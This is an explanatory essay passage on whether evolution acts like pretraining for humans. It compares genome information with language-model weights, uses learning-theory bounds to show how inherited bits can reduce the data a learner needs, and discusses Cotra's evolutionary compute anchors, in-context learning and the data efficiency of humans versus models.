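The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) argue in *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* that "learning" is the wrong word for training a language model, which they see as very fast evolution in an environment of text. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* (2026) offers a mathematical reason for a similar view. Under certain assumptions, selection shifts a population's traits in the direction that raises fitness fastest, much as gradient descent shifts weights in the direction that reduces error fastest. But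 gradient descent changes the weights directly, whereas selection changes only the instructions from which a brain grows.

In Patel's February interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning. He said that models begin as blank slates, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs.

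The essayist Samuel Knoche (2026) writes in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that evolution as an answer "just relocates the question", because whatever evolution supplied must fit in the genome and do some specific job.

### Three ways to count evolution's contribution

People who say that humans benefit from evolution's data may mean the bits a person inherits, the experience that selection acted on, or the computation needed to repeat the search. These can be very different amounts. In Chalmers's experiment, a run tested up to 40,000 genomes on 20 tasks each, for a total of up to 800,000 short lifetimes, and the winning genome held 35 bits.

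The same three counts give opposite answers for people and a language model. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights, which take up 1.12 trillion bits, or 140 gigabytes, at 16 bits each. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. In humans, selection maintains roughly half a billion bits of the genome. Zador writes of "quadrillions of individuals", and in 2020 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated evolution's computation at about 10⁴¹ operations.

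| What is counted | Evolution, for humans | Pretraining, for Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Information passed on | 0.5 billion bits | 1,120 billion bits |
| Experience | quadrillions of lives | 15 trillion tokens |
| Computation | about 10⁴¹ operations | about 6 × 10²⁴ operations |

Evolution passed on about 2,000 times less information than Meta's pretraining run, but used around 10¹⁶ times as much computation.

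The difference in information is larger for newer models. DeepSeek-V3, which Knoche lists among the leading open models, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about 860 times the capacity of the human genome and roughly 10,000 times the part of it that selection maintains.

The genome could hold a smaller model, though. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 124 million weights, which take up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each. The essayist Gwern (2024) observes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2 seems to be better than people at predicting the next token. A genome that is too small for DeepSeek-V3 therefore still has room for a lot of knowledge, although nobody thinks that human DNA contains a language model.

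Evolution and pretraining also retain very different shares of their data. Patel divided the size of Llama 3 70B's weights by the number of training tokens:

1.12 trillion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token.

That figure is for one model from 2024. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, gives 0.36. Both are far below the roughly four bits of information that Knoche estimates a token of text carries. By that estimate, Llama 3 70B was trained on about 50 bits of information for every bit of storage in its weights.

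Selection discards much more. If a quadrillion animals each supplied one bit of feedback by breeding or failing to breed, that would be about two million bits for every bit that selection now maintains in the human genome. Everything those animals saw and learned is lost, except where it affected how many young they had. People therefore don't inherit those lives as a data set, and adding them to a child's experience would greatly exaggerate what the child has to work with.

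### How much data a few bits can save

Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have served as pretraining. A standard result in learning theory allows a rough test of the further claim that so few bits can't save a learner much data.

Suppose that a learner has a set *H* of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It sees *m* independent examples and picks any rule that fits them all. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction *ε* of the time will fit *m* examples by luck with a probability of at most (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−*εm*). With |*H*| rules, the chance that any bad one survives is therefore below |*H*|e^(−*εm*). Setting this equal to a small probability *δ* gives a number of examples that is always enough:

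*m* = (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ *ε*

Suppose the learner inherits *k* correct bits, each of which rules out half of the remaining candidates. The term ln|*H*| falls by *k* ln 2, so the learner needs *k* ln 2 ÷ *ε* fewer examples. With an allowed error rate *ε* of 1 per cent, each inherited bit reduces the number of examples needed by about 69.

The table shows the result for a rule that takes 1,000 bits to specify, with *ε* at 1 per cent and *δ* at 5 per cent.

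| Bits inherited | Bits left to learn | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 69,614 |
| 900 | 100 | 7,231 |
| 990 | 10 | 993 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 300 |

The last row isn't zero because the formula includes the ln(1/*δ*) term even when only one candidate is left and the learner has nothing to check.

At 69 examples per bit, half a billion bits would save about 35 billion examples. By Knoche's estimate, a child has been awake for only about 200 million seconds by age 12. So even though the genome holds very little information compared with a model's weights, it could replace a large amount of childhood experience. The true saving must be far smaller than 35 billion examples, because many of those bits concern the liver or the immune system and no single task could use them all. The formula also gives the number of examples that is enough in the worst case, and real learners often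 need fewer.

A short hint can save much more than 69 examples per bit if each bit rules out more than half of the candidates. For example, suppose a lamp is connected to 20 switches. The switches have about a million possible settings, and a rule specifies whether the lamp is on or off for each one, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. The formula gives 73 million examples, which is far more than the learner would need to go through every setting. If the learner is told that only one switch matters, 669 examples are enough. Only 40 rules remain, because the lamp could depend on any of the 20 switches and could come on when that switch is either up or down.

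The hint "only one switch matters" takes 184 bits at eight bits per character. An engineer can likewise describe a convolutional network's weight sharing in one sentence.

### Why a short program can be expensive to find

The lamp example compares a learner with a good hint to one that has no preferences at all. An ideal learner would do much better without the hint. It could consider every rule but favour those with short descriptions, which is the idea behind Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of perfect prediction. For such a learner, the size of the candidate set matters less than the length *L* of the correct rule's description in bits:

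*m* = (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) ÷ *ε*

Without the hint, the description of the correct rule is 184 bits longer, so the ideal learner needs about 12,800 extra examples instead of 73 million. For this learner, inheriting a few bits reduces the number of examples needed by only a limited amount. But as a commenter on Knoche's essay points out, Solomonoff induction needs little data only because it has unlimited computation.

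The bound is on the number of examples needed and does not include the work of finding a rule that fits them. For a 100-bit program, about 7,200 examples are enough to tell it apart from every other program of that length. But if nothing indicates which programs are nearly right, a learner may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion a second. A learner that inherits the program receives only 100 bits but does not have to do the search.

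Evolution is less blind than random search, because a slightly useful change can spread and later changes can build on it. But it still had to test a huge number of variants on living animals. A small genome could therefore contain the results of a very long search, so its size alone can't show that evolution contributed little.

A result that takes a long search to find may still be easy to find by other means. Chalmers's populations took thousands of trials to reach the delta rule, which engineers had already worked out themselves.

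### Cotra's two evolutionary anchors

Cotra treated information and computation separately in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She used six biological reference points, or anchors, two of which came from evolution.

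Her evolution anchor asks how much computation nervous systems have performed since they first appeared. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a typical moment, most of them no more complex than a tiny worm, and that each one's neurons performed about 10⁴ operations a second. A billion years is somewhat more than 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is roughly

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

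Cotra's genome anchor starts instead from the amount of information in the genome. It assumes that the AI system would have about as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes, around 750 million. The system would still use as much computation per second as a brain, and would learn from feedback that arrives slowly, as evolution's does. The resulting estimate is around 10³³ operations, a hundred million times lower than the other anchor's. Cotra gave each of the two anchors a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast.

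Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that engineers and evolution use computation so differently that how much one needed is almost no guide to how much the other needs. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected in 2022 that the evolution anchor counts animals' neurons but not their environment. A program that repeated evolution would have to simulate that environment too, which might take many times more computation. The 10⁴¹ figure is therefore not a safe upper limit, even though engineers could probably avoid most of evolution's wasted trials.

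The genome anchor has a different weakness. A byte of DNA is more like a parameter in Shuvaev and colleagues' g-network, or in the rule that Kirsch and Schmidhuber's connections shared, than like a weight in a finished brain. Counting such parameters may indicate how much evolution had to discover, but it doesn't show how hard each one was to find.

### In-context learning as a lifetime

Language models can also learn without changing their weights. A model that sees a few examples of an unfamiliar notation will often use it correctly, which is called in-context learning. Patel suggested to Karpathy that pretraining is therefore like evolution, because gradient descent produces the ability to learn in context just as evolution produced the ability to learn during a lifetime. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's system had the same structure, with parameters that stayed fixed while its memories changed.

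Patel added that in-context learning isn't gradient descent. Karpathy wasn't so sure, and recalled a study in which a network saw pairs of numbers that lay on a line and learned to predict the next one, apparently by something like gradient descent inside its layers. Knoche notes that researchers still dispute this explanation. The analogy holds either way, because an outer process can build an inner one that works on the same principle.

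The analogy fits less well when we compare how much information each stage can hold. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits. A million tokens, the context length that Amodei mentioned, would carry at most 17 million bits, while the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 66,000 times as many. In people, the share that could come from lifetime learning is far larger. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, or 200,000 for every bit that selection maintains in the genome.

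A commenter on *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* objects to the analogy for this reason, and guesses that people learn 99.9 per cent of what they know, if knowledge means synaptic strengths. That is plausible as a claim about storage, but it leaves open how much of a person's ability depends on the other 0.1 per cent.

Patel pointed out that Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context, 35 million times the 0.07 bits per token that it has room to keep from pretraining. He wondered whether this could be why models seem most intelligent in context. But the model calculates those 320 kilobytes from the text and its own weights, so each token adds at most 17 bits of new information. That is still about 230 times 0.07, which fits Karpathy's description of pretrained knowledge as a "hazy recollection" and the context as working memory.

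A model also loses what it learned in context when the context ends. A child's first words change her brain in ways that help her learn the next ones, and the changes last. A model that works out a new notation in one conversation has to work it out again in the next, unless someone saves the text or retrains the weights. Sutton regards this as a basic defect. Amodei allows for it by placing in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

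Patel then asked Amodei why, if models learn so well in context, companies build training environments to teach them particular skills, such as using the messaging program Slack. Amodei answered that the aim is to train models on a broad range of tasks, which he expects will help them generalise. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise.

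### Which data comparisons survive

Counting inherited bits as if they were text barely narrows the gap in language exposure between people and language models. At four bits per token, half a billion bits equal about 130 million tokens, which would raise a person's total from 200 million to 330 million. Knoche lists open models that trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which would still be 45,000 to 120,000 times as many.

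Knoche uses a figure of 100 million words for a 12-year-old's language exposure and calls it about four orders of magnitude less than a leading model's training text. But the models on Knoche's list were trained on 150,000 to 400,000 times as much text, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude.

This gap in how much language each learner needs to encounter is real, but it is poor evidence about the quality of the brain's learning algorithm. The lamp example shows that a bit of inherited structure can help a learner far more than a bit of text. Evolution may have supplied such structure, but the child's other experience may have too, and the brain's size could also help.

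Children take in a lot besides words. Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. That is about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Gwern considers such totals meaningless because what people see from one moment to the next is extremely repetitive. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Knoche's essay, writes that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data, as far as he remembers, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else. The amount of visual data therefore probably doesn't explain why children need so little language.

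Knoche also points to the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses, since larger networks tend to need less data. Patel replies with the formula from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, which predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

If developers have balanced *N* and *D* to make the best use of their computation, giving the model infinitely many parameters reduces the data it needs by a factor of

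(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*)

With the study's original values of 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*, the factor is 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten, which is far smaller than a gap of 100,000. But the formula describes one family of networks, and people may be on a different curve because of an inherited architecture or learning rule.

Some comparisons in video games look much less lopsided when people can't use much of what they already know. Knoche cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or enemies. Players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of less than two. Most of what they lost was knowledge from childhood, such as what a ladder is for, and they could still rely on older expectations about space and about objects continuing to exist. The experiment therefore shows that a prior helps players,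 but not how much of that prior evolution supplied.

Programs have also caught up in some games. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each. Its median score was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. People still outscored every learning program in the comparison on nine of the games, most of which require long exploration.

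Comparisons between people and models are fairest when both have already had general preparation. Patel argues that educated people can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, whereas developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of a single skill for models that have already finished pretraining. Evolution is a weaker explanation for this difference, because pretraining has given the models a head start too. Knoche counters that a leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. The two observations are compatible, because reading a manual changes only the model's context, while training on the experts' examples changes its weights.

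Driving raises the same issue. A teenager learns in a few dozen hours, but only after some 16 years of seeing and moving, so it is misleading to compare those hours with the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. Byrnes accepts this and proposes a fairer test, in which a learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then gets 30 hours in a car. He says that no existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person that way, and that companies would already be using one if it existed. Knoche thinks the main obstacle may be the small computers in cars, and gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is nearly 600 times as long as 30 hours, but the program would start without the teenager's years of earlier experience.
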